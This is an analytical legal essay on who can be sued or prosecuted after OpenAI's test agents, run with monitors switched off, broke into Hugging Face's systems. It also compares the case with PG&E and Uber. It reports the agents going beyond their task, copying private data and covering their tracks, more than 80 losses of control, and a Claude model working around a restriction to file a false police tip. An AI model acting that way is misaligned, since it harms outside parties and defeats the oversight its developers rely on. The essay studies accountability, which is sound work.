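The first official response came in August, when fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, arguing that it may have broken state and federal laws, including those on consumer protection and data privacy. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, lists the signatories, who include the attorneys general of Texas and Florida but not California.

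They demanded that OpenAI preserve its records, protect employees who report harmful conduct from retaliation, and stop the kind of testing that led to the breach until it could show the testing was safe. The last demand is the most ambitious, but OpenAI had no legal duty to obey it because a letter from an attorney general is not a court order. The demand to keep records has more force because a company that destroys evidence when it expects a lawsuit can face court penalties.

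Consumer protection law may not fit this incident well. Pennsylvania's announcement describes the model as one that OpenAI "released", but the main model was for internal use only. No consumer bought it, and Hugging Face was not acting as OpenAI's customer when the agents attacked. The states would have a stronger case if they showed that OpenAI misled ChatGPT users about how safely it works.

The letter does not seem to have led quickly to a lawsuit over the hack. The BBC, cited in Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026), reported in November that California's suit appeared to be the first by a state over the incident. Florida had asked a court in late September to halt OpenAI's development of new models, but that case concerns ChatGPT more broadly.

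### Can a group that nobody hacked sue?

On September 29, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that CNBC thought this was the first public case that tried to hold an AI developer liable for harm done by its rogue systems. LASST doesn't claim that the agents touched its computers.

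LASST sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Because the ban covers "unlawful" practices, claimants can base a case on a breach of another statute. LASST relies on the state's anti-hacking law, under which normally only the owner or lessee of the affected computers or data can sue for damages. Suing under the Unfair Competition Law avoids that restriction, but LASST cannot claim damages because that law does not offer them to private claimants.

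LASST must also show that it has standing, meaning a sufficient stake in the dispute to sue. Since 2004, the Unfair Competition Law has required private claimants to have lost money or property because of the unfair practice. LASST says it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack.

The California Supreme Court accepted an argument of this kind in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023). A doctors' association had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy that it considered harmful, and the court held that this could count as a loss if the time was not spent on the lawsuit itself. Federal courts are stricter. In 2024 the US Supreme Court ruled that medical groups could not challenge the approval of an abortion drug merely because they had spent money opposing it. That ruling does not bind California courts on state-law claims, which may be one reason LASST sued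 there.

Still, LASST's position is weaker than the doctors'. The insurer's policy affected the association's members, but nobody has identified a LASST member whom the agents harmed. OpenAI can also argue that a group founded to work on technology safety was doing its ordinary job when it responded to an AI incident. A judge could reasonably rule either way.

If LASST clears that hurdle, it has to prove a breach. It alleges that the agents "knowingly" entered Hugging Face's systems, and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused this with actual knowledge or "in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). There is some evidence that the agents acted knowingly, since METR found agents that joined the attack after reasoning that it was outside their task. But it is far from clear that a court would treat an agent's reasoning as OpenAI's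 knowledge.

LASST therefore needs evidence about people, and it points to OpenAI's decisions to disable safeguards and to give agents tasks that they could not solve as intended. OpenAI's own figures partly support this argument. Its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other during the incident. However, METR says that the impossible tasks were included by accident. That may have been careless, but it would not show that anyone at OpenAI knew an agent would hack another company to complete one.

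California's AB 316 bars OpenAI from using its agents' autonomy as a defense, but LASST must still prove knowledge. LASST's other argument, that it is unfair for OpenAI to leave outsiders to bear the consequences of its risky decisions, avoids this problem because it could be true whatever anyone at OpenAI knew. However, California's courts have not settled on a single test of unfairness.

LASST wants a court to bar OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" computers without permission. The law already forbids such access, so the order would mainly make a repeat easier to punish, as contempt of court. Because it would cover only knowing access, it would not have prevented the July attack if nobody at OpenAI knew what the agents were doing. LASST also wants an order against unfair practices that threaten serious harm to the public, which might cover how OpenAI tests its models.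 LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told Axios that he hopes an injunction would lead the whole industry to change how it develops AI.

OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

### Why hasn't Hugging Face sued?

Hugging Face could easily show standing. As the owner of the hacked computers, it could sue directly under the anti-hacking law for compensation and an injunction, or bring a negligence claim. It is not a party to LASST's case, and there is no sign that it has filed its own.

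Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, soon said that "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. His statement would not defeat a negligence claim, which does not require malice, but OpenAI's lawyers would quote it to a jury.

Hugging Face may also have had more to gain from cooperation. When it first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives vetted security teams wider access to its models. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Delangue publicly asked for more: the release of the details of the hack and $100 million worth of computing resources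 for building cyber defences. A court would probably not have awarded anything close to that amount for a few days' intrusion and the clean-up.

A lawsuit would have drawbacks for Hugging Face. OpenAI's lawyers could demand records of the company's security and argue that weaknesses in it contributed to the loss, which might worry customers more than the hack did. Hugging Face may also be reluctant to sue an AI developer because it depends on AI developers to put their models on its platform. These are guesses about its motives, and the company may simply be waiting. The anti-hacking law gives a victim three years to sue, counted from the act or from discovering the damage.

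If it never does, almost no claim for compensation would remain, because the other claimants are asking for orders and penalties. LASST's standing would also matter more, because when a victim has good commercial reasons to forgive a powerful company, only unharmed third parties and public officials are left to take the company to court.

### The Federal Trade Commission asks for documents

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, began looking into AI companies in the summer. In mid-October, CBS News reported that the agency had confirmed subpoenaing Anthropic and OpenAI (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, and people at other AI companies received similar demands.

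The FTC is relying on its general power over unfair or deceptive business practices, which predates AI by decades. Lina Khan, a former head of the agency, argued in September that law enforcers already had the authority to hold companies and their chief executives responsible for dangerous or defective products, according to *美, 해킹 등 AI 사고 소송 활발...사전 예측 여부 관건* (정, 2026), a Korean account of New York Times reporting.

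Khan is right that the FTC can act without a new law, but it usually cannot impose a fine for a first violation of the general ban. It can obtain an order and then seek penalties if the company violates that order. The inquiry is therefore more likely to change what OpenAI and Anthropic have to do than to cost them much money immediately. The agency has so far accused neither company of breaking the law over these incidents.

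### California goes to court

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was in a stronger position than most regulators because his office had negotiated with OpenAI a year earlier. OpenAI began as a non-profit, and in 2025 it needed California and Delaware not to object to its plan for a new corporate structure. In his office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta said he had secured concessions to ensure, among other things, that "safety will be prioritized".

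OpenAI put those promises in a signed agreement. According to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a report by Politico, the agreement is binding and requires an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. Critics doubt that it has changed much. The *OpenAI Report Card* criticises the fact that nine of the eleven directors of the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, also sit on the for-profit company's board. The agreement required the Foundation to appoint a director who is not on the company's board, and the Foundation appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano on September 9, about six weeks before the deadline.

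That appointment shows the agreement can make OpenAI do specific things by specific dates. A promise to prioritise safety is harder to enforce, because OpenAI can say it prioritised safety but made a mistake. Perhaps for this reason, the title page of California's complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute but not the agreement. Bonta can still use the agreement as leverage in negotiations, and he has named the Foundation as a defendant alongside the for-profit company.

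The California Attorney General's office opened an investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 30. The office sued on November 16. According to the Attorney General, OpenAI had by then handed over only public information, its own blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively.

Under the Unfair Competition Law, Bonta has to show that OpenAI's practices were unlawful, unfair or likely to deceive the public, but not that the state lost money. His best evidence probably concerns deception. He alleges that OpenAI assured people that it tested dangerous models under strict control and constant oversight. He also accuses it of failing to provide the continuous monitoring described in its own safety policy, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and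 attacked websites* (2026). OpenAI has admitted that its reasoning monitors did not run on the tests in question. It may reply that it never promised to monitor every internal test, so much will depend on the exact wording of its public statements and policy.

The other claim is for public nuisance, which means interfering with a right that a whole community shares. Traditional examples are blocking a road and polluting a river. A city or state can ask a court to order whoever is responsible to remove the nuisance. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing endangers everyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet, and that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from a company's experiments.

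Courts disagree about how far nuisance law extends. In 2017, a California appeals court largely upheld a nuisance ruling against companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. In 2021, Oklahoma's highest court threw out a nuisance judgment against a maker of opioid painkillers. The lead paint ruling helps Bonta because it also concerned a company's knowledge of a danger, but lead paint was already on the walls of many homes. Bonta needs to show a continuing danger, and OpenAI can argue that its agents harmed one company and that a fear of worse attacks is not yet a nuisance.

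### More than 80 incidents

According to Xinhua's account of the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, or roughly one in three.

The figure of 80 is credible in that it came from the defendant, but it is less clear what it measures. Bonta complains that OpenAI would not give him detailed information about all the incidents, so his office may not know how serious most of them were. An agent that briefly reached a forbidden website might count the same as one that took over another company's servers. Reports in September that AI companies were examining tens of thousands of possible incidents suggest that the total depends greatly on how an incident is defined.

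Many escapes before July, even minor ones, would help California argue that the attack was foreseeable, because OpenAI could hardly call another one unimaginable. Bonta also relies on nearly a decade of OpenAI's own warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks when he calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

The gap between 80 and 27 is more useful for a deception claim, but a company does not deceive the public merely by keeping something private. Bonta would have to show that OpenAI's silence made its other statements misleading, for example if OpenAI had implied that there were only 27.

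### Has California singled out OpenAI?

OpenAI's main public reply is that the suit singles it out for "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". This is partly true, given its competitors' disclosures, but it is much less useful as a legal defence because a defendant can be liable even when others have done the same thing.

Courts can consider industry practice when deciding what counts as reasonable care, but a whole industry can be careless. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 American case, judges held tugboat owners liable for not carrying working radios, even though few tugs had them. If every major developer had identified the risk that agents would escape, OpenAI would find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen it.

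The reply is stronger as an argument about what the court should do. Other developers could still run similar tests, so an order against OpenAI might slow one company without making the public much safer. That would be a better reason to pursue the others too, or to pass a law that covers them all, than to leave OpenAI alone.

California wants court orders, OpenAI's profits from the disputed practices, and repayment of any money improperly obtained. It also wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, a total that could be very small or very large depending on how the court counts violations. No court has yet ruled on these requests.

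### Brussels prepares to investigate

On December 4, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month. The Commission had reportedly already asked both companies how they test and contain their models.

The European Commission's powers are newer and potentially much stronger than the FTC's. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in Europe and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The attack on Hugging Face came about three weeks before those powers took effect. OpenAI could therefore argue against a fine for its conduct in July, though developers' duties under the Act had already applied for almost a year.

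The Act's exemption for research is a more serious obstacle. The Next Web noted in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, published in October, that some lawyers think the exemption excludes this kind of testing from the law. The main model in the attack existed only inside OpenAI, so the exemption might well cover it. But agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and by OpenAI's account they copied some private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. The Commission may be able to get around the exemption if it can show that Sol was already on the European market.

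### How far has each case got?

| Response | Step reached by early December 2026 | What has to happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Noticed the attack and reported it to law enforcement | It would have to decide to sue |
| Fifteen attorneys general | Pursuing OpenAI by letter | A state would have to turn its demands into a case |
| LASST | Pursuing OpenAI in court | It must show standing, then prove a breach |
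| FTC | Pursuing OpenAI and Anthropic by subpoena | The agency must decide whether to accuse anyone |
| California | Pursuing OpenAI in court | It must get the evidence and prove its claims |
| European Commission | Preparing to pursue OpenAI and Anthropic | It must open an investigation and deal with the research exemption |

The early steps went quickly, largely because of the companies involved. Hugging Face had the skill to notice the attack but did not know which developer's model was behind it. The public learned that on July 21, when OpenAI disclosed that the model was its own. If the developer had kept quiet, the victim might not have known whom to sue, even with thousands of logged actions.

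No case has since gone past the third of the seven steps from harm to accountability. Nobody has proved a violation, so there have been no sanctions. Yet OpenAI had already begun to change its conduct, which is supposed to be the last step. By the end of August, it had isolated the experimental model, delayed important training runs and required monitoring for tests of its more capable models. It described the disruption to its research as significant.

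Those changes came before LASST and California sued, so neither lawsuit can have directly caused them. OpenAI may have wanted to prevent another attack on its own systems, which its agents had also compromised. It also came under public pressure within days. Fortune (2026) reported on July 24 that executives at other AI companies were demanding a fuller explanation. OpenAI promised a technical report that same day, before the fifteen attorneys general wrote.

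OpenAI can also reverse changes it made voluntarily. According to California's complaint, on September 25 the company announced a pause in training its most capable models, and it ended the pause on October 1. If a court had ordered the pause, OpenAI would have needed the judge's permission to end it.

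## Can anyone be prosecuted for a crime that software committed unprompted?

Every case so far over the Hugging Face attack is civil. Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement, and a person who had done what OpenAI's agents did would very likely be facing charges. Yet the FBI had not publicly announced any investigation by late September, according to ABC News' *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026). The basic reason, according to Sokhansanj's *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (2026), is that hacking law assumes a human who meant to break in.

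### What the hacking law requires

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 is the main US hacking law. It covers almost every computer connected to the internet, and victims can also use it to sue. The table lists its main offences, based on the official text from GovInfo.

| Offence | What the defendant must do on purpose | What must follow |
|---|---|---|
| Taking information | Access a computer without authorisation | The defendant obtains information |
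| Computer fraud | Access a computer without authorisation, in order to defraud | The defendant gets something of value |
| Intentional damage | Send a program, code or command | Damage that the defendant intended |
| Reckless damage | Access a computer without authorisation | Damage that the defendant recklessly risked |
| Damage and loss | Access a computer without authorisation | Damage and loss, whether or not the defendant expected them |

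OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's servers and took information, but no human at OpenAI chose to do either, which is a problem for a prosecutor. According to *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026), the Justice Department also tells its prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. By OpenAI's account, its staff did not make the connection to Hugging Face until a week after the attack ended.

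Some lawyers think a charge is still possible. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) point to the offence of reckless damage. OpenAI left its models a restricted link to the outside world while their safeguards were off, and a prosecutor could call this reckless disregard of a known risk.

Perhaps it was, but in this offence the word "recklessly" applies only to the damage, and the defendant must still have accessed the computer intentionally. The two precedents the lawyers cite don't solve this problem. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program that copied itself across university, government and military computers and did far more damage than he expected. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction because he had meant the program to get into other people's computers, even if he hadn't meant to harm them. In a 2021 civil case, a judge let a car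 owner sue Porsche over a remote software update that did unintended damage. But Porsche had at least chosen to send the update, while nobody at OpenAI chose to send anything to Hugging Face.

OpenAI intended its agents to attack only targets inside the test. A prosecutor might argue that it still intended them to hack, since that was the purpose of the test. But someone who fires at a target on a shooting range and hits a passer-by has not committed murder, though he may be guilty of manslaughter if he was careless enough. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act has no equivalent of manslaughter, so carelessly letting a program loose is not an offence under it.

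The legal difficulty arises only when nobody told the software to commit the crime. A person who tells an AI agent to break into a bank can be prosecuted, because federal law has long treated anyone who wilfully causes a criminal act as if he had done it himself, even if he used a child or another innocent party to do it.

### If the agents were employees

At a Senate hearing on September 30, Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm suggested replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" throughout the published reports on the OpenAI attack. The result, he said, would read like an indictment with the defendant's own confession in it.

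This is a fair description of what the agents did. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese account of the hearing, reports that the agents tried to cover their tracks, which a jury would take as good evidence of guilt if an employee had done it. But the substitution also adds what a prosecutor lacks, a human who knew what was going on. Ohm seems to accept this, because 葉 also reports his view that current law has trouble with hacking that no human intended. His test is therefore a better argument for changing the law than for charging OpenAI under it.

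The test also produces different results for different incidents. In July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had got into the live systems of three organisations during security tests. Cohen and colleagues explain that the tests had an internet connection by mistake, and that the models had been told they had none. An employee who hacked a real company after being told by the boss that there was no outside connection would have a decent defence. OpenAI's agents would have a weaker one, because some of them had recognised that the attack was outside their task.

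Leonard Bailey, a former head of the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he would not be looking at a charge under the current statute. He is also unsure that amending it would help, because hacking laws are supposed to be neutral between technologies. That second doubt seems less serious, because Congress could keep the law neutral by making it a crime to release any automated tool without reasonable controls, whether or not the tool uses AI.

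Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at the firm Rimon, is more optimistic about existing law. Kajunju argues that only the first company whose agents hacked somebody could claim it didn't know they were capable of it, and that after a few more incidents, the next company must be acting knowingly.

How far this goes depends on what "knowingly" means. Criminal courts usually ask what the defendant knew about a particular act. Suppose that one test run in 10,000 ends with an agent breaking into a stranger's computer. A developer that carries out 30,000 runs has about a 95% chance of causing at least one break-in (1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰), so in a sense it knows what will happen, but it would expect no break-in on any given run. Similarly, a construction firm that puts up enough skyscrapers can be almost sure that a worker will die on one of them, and nobody charges it with murder when that happens.

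Kajunju's argument is stronger for proving recklessness, which requires only that the defendant knew of a serious risk and took it anyway. After the summer of 2026, no major developer can deny knowing about the risk. Kajunju concedes that applying the statute to agents could be complicated. The main complication is that the statute requires intentional access.

### What federal law enforcement has said

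At a congressional hearing in September, Senator Josh Hawley asked FBI director Kash Patel about rogue AI agents. Patel said that the bureau had limited resources and needed to pursue people who create models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". He said it could not punish people who had built something lawfully if a criminal then took it and changed it.

The Hugging Face attack fits neither description, because OpenAI did not build its models to commit crimes and no criminal stole them. Alston & Bird (2026) note that no malicious human seems to have started the attack and no human directed it step by step. If the FBI follows Patel's approach, it will not investigate a developer over an accident of this kind, however careless the developer was.

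Attorney General Todd Blanche has said the Justice Department has no plans to regulate AI but will investigate "if anyone associated with AI violates criminal law". This commits him to very little, because the dispute is over whether anyone has violated criminal law when software acts unprompted.

The two statements matter because investigators often learn what people knew only after they start looking. A grand jury can demand internal messages that a journalist or a rival company will never see. If the FBI investigates only where criminal purpose is apparent from the start, it may miss an executive who ignored a warning.

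Officially, the government is keen to use the hacking law. In June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which tells the attorney general to prioritise cases against anyone who uses AI to access or damage a computer illegally. Cohen and colleagues think the order exposes companies to risks that did not exist a few months earlier. Baker McKenzie describes it as aimed at people who use agents for malicious purposes, which seems closer to its wording. Either way, a president can set prosecutors' priorities but cannot create a new crime.

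Matthew Galeotti, then acting head of the Justice Department's criminal division, had taken a similar position to Patel's in an August 2025 speech, saying that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime". He was speaking about digital currencies, but he added that the law is neutral between technologies. These are statements of policy, which can change. Prosecutors generally have five years to bring a federal charge, so a later administration could still charge somebody over the July attack.

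### How a company can be guilty

A company has no mind, so courts usually attribute an employee's intent to it. In *New York Central* (1909), the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a railway whose assistant traffic manager had given illegal rebates to favoured customers. Under this rule, a company is guilty of a crime that an employee commits in the course of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. It can be guilty even if prosecutors never charge the employee.

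Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?* predicts that companies will increasingly face criminal liability through their AI agents in the same way, which would turn Ohm's substitution into law. That would be a large step. The railway rule attributes an employee's guilt to the company, but an AI agent has no guilt to attribute, so a court would first have to treat the agent as if it were a guilty employee.

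Prosecutors can sometimes prove what a company knew by combining what different employees knew. In the 1980s, the Bank of New England repeatedly let a customer withdraw more than $10,000 in cash without filing the report that federal law required. Some of its staff knew about the withdrawals and others knew about the rule. In 1987 an appeals court upheld the bank's conviction and approved the trial judge's instruction to the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what its employees knew.

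Some OpenAI staff knew that the safeguards were off, and others had seen an agent get forbidden internet access in May. Together they knew a good deal about the danger. But if no employee knew that the agents were inside Hugging Face, pooling employees' knowledge can't show that the company knew. Courts are also more reluctant to pool employees' intentions than their knowledge, and the hacking law requires intentional access.

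Wilful blindness is a more promising route. A defendant who strongly suspects something and deliberately avoids finding out can count as having known it. OpenAI did not run its reasoning monitors on these tests, and a case would depend on why. If staff left them off to save time or computing power, they were careless, but if somebody did so for fear of what the monitors would show, a prosecutor would have the beginnings of a case. Only internal records could settle this, and California is still trying to get them. Even if they showed that somebody suspected an agent might escape, that would not prove the person suspected it was inside a particular company's servers.

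Some crimes require only recklessness or gross carelessness rather than intent. Jack Nelson, a security executive and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, compared AI developers to a tiger owner who leaves the cage unlocked, though he was not sure he would go quite that far. In the nearest criminal precedent, Marjorie Knoller of San Francisco kept two huge dogs that threatened or attacked people and other animals in about 30 incidents. She ignored advice to muzzle them, and in 2001 they killed a neighbour. A jury convicted her of second-degree murder, although she had not wanted anybody to die.

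Whether OpenAI's 80-odd losses of control amount to a similar record depends on what the company did after each one. Knoller also had direct charge of her dogs, while a large company spreads its decisions over many people. Juries and prosecutors have been more lenient with manufacturers. In 1980, an Indiana jury acquitted Ford of reckless homicide over three deaths in a Pinto, even though prosecutors argued that executives had known the car's fuel tank was dangerous. Arizona prosecutors later found no basis for charging Uber over a fatal crash by one of its self-driving cars, and the backup driver faced charges instead.

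Some offences require no guilty mind. Legislatures have created them mostly in fields such as food, drugs and pollution, where a company can harm many people without meaning to. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president, who had been fined $250 over rats in a warehouse, because he had the authority to prevent the problem. No comparable federal offence covers an AI agent that escapes from a test. If Congress created one, prosecutors would not have to find an employee who knew about the break-in, but many lawyers would object to convicting people who had not knowingly done wrong.

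### PG&E and 84 counts of manslaughter

A company can be successfully prosecuted even when no individual seems guilty enough to charge, as happened with Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), a Californian utility. In November 2018, a worn hook broke on a roughly century-old transmission tower, and a live cable came loose. The resulting Camp Fire killed 85 people and destroyed most of the town of Paradise. Prosecutors charged no individual, but in June 2020 PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter and one of unlawfully starting a fire. Its chief executive, Bill Johnson, entered a separate guilty plea in court for each manslaughter count.

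Nobody at PG&E had decided to burn down a town, so there was no employee's deliberate crime to attribute to the company. Pooling employees' knowledge would have helped more, because knowledge of an ageing line builds up over decades among inspectors, engineers and the managers who set their budgets. But the case was possible because involuntary manslaughter in California doesn't require intent to harm. It requires criminal negligence, which is much worse carelessness than a civil claimant has to prove. Because PG&E pleaded guilty, no jury had to decide whose carelessness counted as the company's.

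The judge imposed a fine of about $3.5 million, the most that state law allowed, and PG&E paid another $500,000 towards the cost of the investigation. The company took in about $17 billion in 2019, so the fine was less than two hours of its revenue.

PG&E also agreed to civil settlements worth about $25.5 billion with victims, insurers and local governments, including $13.5 billion for the victims, half of it in shares. The settlements covered several other fires too, so not all of the money relates to the 84 deaths. But the victims' settlement alone was nearly 4,000 times the fine, so if the money changed PG&E's conduct, it was because of the civil claims.

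A conviction also establishes guilt in public and allows a judge to supervise the company through probation. But PG&E was already on probation when the Camp Fire started. A federal jury had convicted it in 2016 of safety crimes connected with a gas pipeline explosion that killed eight people in San Bruno, and it had paid a $3 million fine.

An AI developer's criminal exposure therefore depends heavily on what kind of harm its agent does. If an agent wiped a hospital's records and patients died, a Californian prosecutor could consider a manslaughter charge without relying on the hacking law. The attack on Hugging Face was more deliberate than a broken hook, at least on the agents' part, but it killed nobody. The maximum fine for a company convicted of a federal felony is usually $500,000 per offence, or twice the gain or loss if that is more. On the facts known so far, a conviction would damage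 OpenAI's reputation far more than its finances.

### Florida and OpenAI

Florida has opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI, although it concerns a chatbot's conversations with a user, not a rogue agent. On April 17, 2025, a gunman killed two people and injured several others at Florida State University. After reading the alleged gunman's exchanges with ChatGPT, state prosecutors began investigating the company in spring 2026. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, from the Florida Attorney General's Office, described the criminal investigation as ongoing when the state filed its civil suit. There has been no sign of charges since.

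Here a human did commit the crime, so the question is whether OpenAI helped him. To be guilty of helping under American law, a person or company must generally have wanted the crime to succeed, and knowing that some customers are criminals is not enough. Just Security contrasts two prosecutions. Managers of Backpage, a website full of prostitution advertisements, edited the advertisements to disguise them and coached customers on getting past the site's own rules. Three were convicted at trial after two others pleaded guilty. Prosecutors charged FedEx with shipping drugs from illegal online pharmacies despite repeated warnings, but it had treated those pharmacies like any other customer, and the government dropped the case four days into the trial.

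OpenAI looks much more like FedEx. It offers the same chatbot to hundreds of millions of people, and a prosecutor would need evidence that it wanted to help a killer. Florida might do better arguing recklessness, if it could show that OpenAI ignored specific warnings about this user.

The civil suit avoids most of these problems. Uthmeier filed it on June 1, 2026, against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, under Florida's law on unfair and deceptive trade practices. He alleges that they marketed ChatGPT to the public, including children, while hiding serious risks and suppressing internal warnings. The suit seeks damages and an end to the practices. The case is pending.

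In late September, Uthmeier used the same case to ask the court to stop OpenAI from developing new models (Rohrer, 2026, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*). No ruling has been reported. An order to stop would hurt OpenAI far more than any fine discussed so far, but a judge may hesitate to halt a company's worldwide research because of what it told Florida consumers about an existing product.

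Uthmeier also wants to change the criminal law. According to WFSU's *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026), he said in September that he would push for criminal penalties on companies whose AI products aid or abet crimes. This remains a proposal, and Florida's next regular legislative session does not start until March 2027. If a law adopted that wording and treated the product as the abettor, prosecutors might no longer have to prove that anyone at the company wanted to help.

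### What the Senate bill would change

The AI Agent Accountability Act would deal with hacking more directly. Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced it on October 1, the day after the hearing at which Ohm spoke. It would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and make both operators and developers of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*).

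According to 葉, an operator would be liable under the bill if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. A developer would be liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of hacking. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could both bring cases.

The rule for developers is the radical part, because "should have known" is a negligence standard and would supply the missing equivalent of manslaughter. The large developers test their models' hacking skills before release and often publish the results, so they could hardly deny knowing about them. A case would depend mostly on whether their safeguards were reasonable. In OpenAI's case, a prosecutor would no longer have to show that anyone meant to enter Hugging Face's servers, and could focus on the monitoring that was switched off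 and the warnings that nobody acted on.

Murphy thinks that executives might deserve prison for inadequate safeguards if their products do damage. But experts still disagree about how to contain an AI agent, and a jury would have to find beyond reasonable doubt that a particular set of precautions was unreasonable. An engineer could follow common industry practice and learn only at trial that it was criminal. The bill would be fairer if Congress or a regulator first defined the minimum safeguards.

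It might also affect what companies write down. Cohen and colleagues already advise them to record every decision to relax a safeguard, with the reasons and the names of those who approved it, because a documented risk analysis can defend against a charge of recklessness. But a prosecutor could use the same record to show who knew about the risk. A careless company might therefore prefer not to keep one, though a careful company still should want to.

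Giving state attorneys general a role could matter as much as the new offences, because the FBI has shown so little interest. Political opposition may stop the bill, however. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley's support for AI regulation puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House. Even if the bill passed, it could not be used to punish the July attack, because the US Constitution forbids retrospective criminal laws.

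### Whom could the Philadelphia police charge?

In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic disclosed such incidents in a report on October 9 and said that in most cases Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Fortune reported that month that the tip had been marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

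The police filtered out the tip, but they did not discover that an AI model had sent it. They depended on Anthropic to tell them, much as Hugging Face depended on OpenAI to learn whose agents had attacked it. 葉 reports that at the September hearing, Senator Ruben Gallego raised the lack of mandatory reporting of rogue models. Without such a duty, police may keep treating false evidence from an AI model as if it came from an ordinary crank.

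Once they knew, the police complained publicly. They could also investigate by asking Anthropic for its logs or getting a warrant for them. Pennsylvania makes it a crime to pretend to give the police information about an offence when you know that you have none. The tip fits that description very well, but the crime requires knowledge, and there is no evidence that any human at Anthropic knew about the tip when Claude sent it. An employee who watched the model fill in the form and let it continue might be a suspect, but one who only set up the test badly would not be.

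Charging Anthropic itself would be harder in a Pennsylvania court than in a federal one. For most crimes, Pennsylvania requires proof that the board or a senior manager authorised the offence or recklessly tolerated it, and managers who did not know about a tip could hardly have tolerated it. That would change if false tips kept arriving after October and Anthropic did nothing about them. Even then, the offence is minor, with a maximum fine of $2,500.

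## Who ended up answering when driverless cars hurt people?

None of the cases over the rogue agents of 2026 has ended, so nobody knows who will be held liable for what those agents did. The legal record for driverless cars is longer: a self-driving test car first killed a pedestrian in 2018, and since then several very rich companies have faced prosecutors, juries and regulators over what their cars did.

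### Uber in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, when one of Uber's test cars hit and killed her. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash, but the software kept switching between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and it restarted its prediction of her path with each switch. Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside a crosswalk. They had also disabled the emergency braking that Volvo built into the car, and they made their own system wait a second before braking hard so that false alarms would not cause sudden stops.

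Uber relied on a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, to take over in an emergency. Police concluded that she had been watching a television show on her phone. Her lawyers said she was only listening to it.

As Vasquez's employer, Uber would very likely have been liable for her carelessness as well as its own. No court decided the point, because Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks for an undisclosed sum. In the criminal case, prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging the company, but a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

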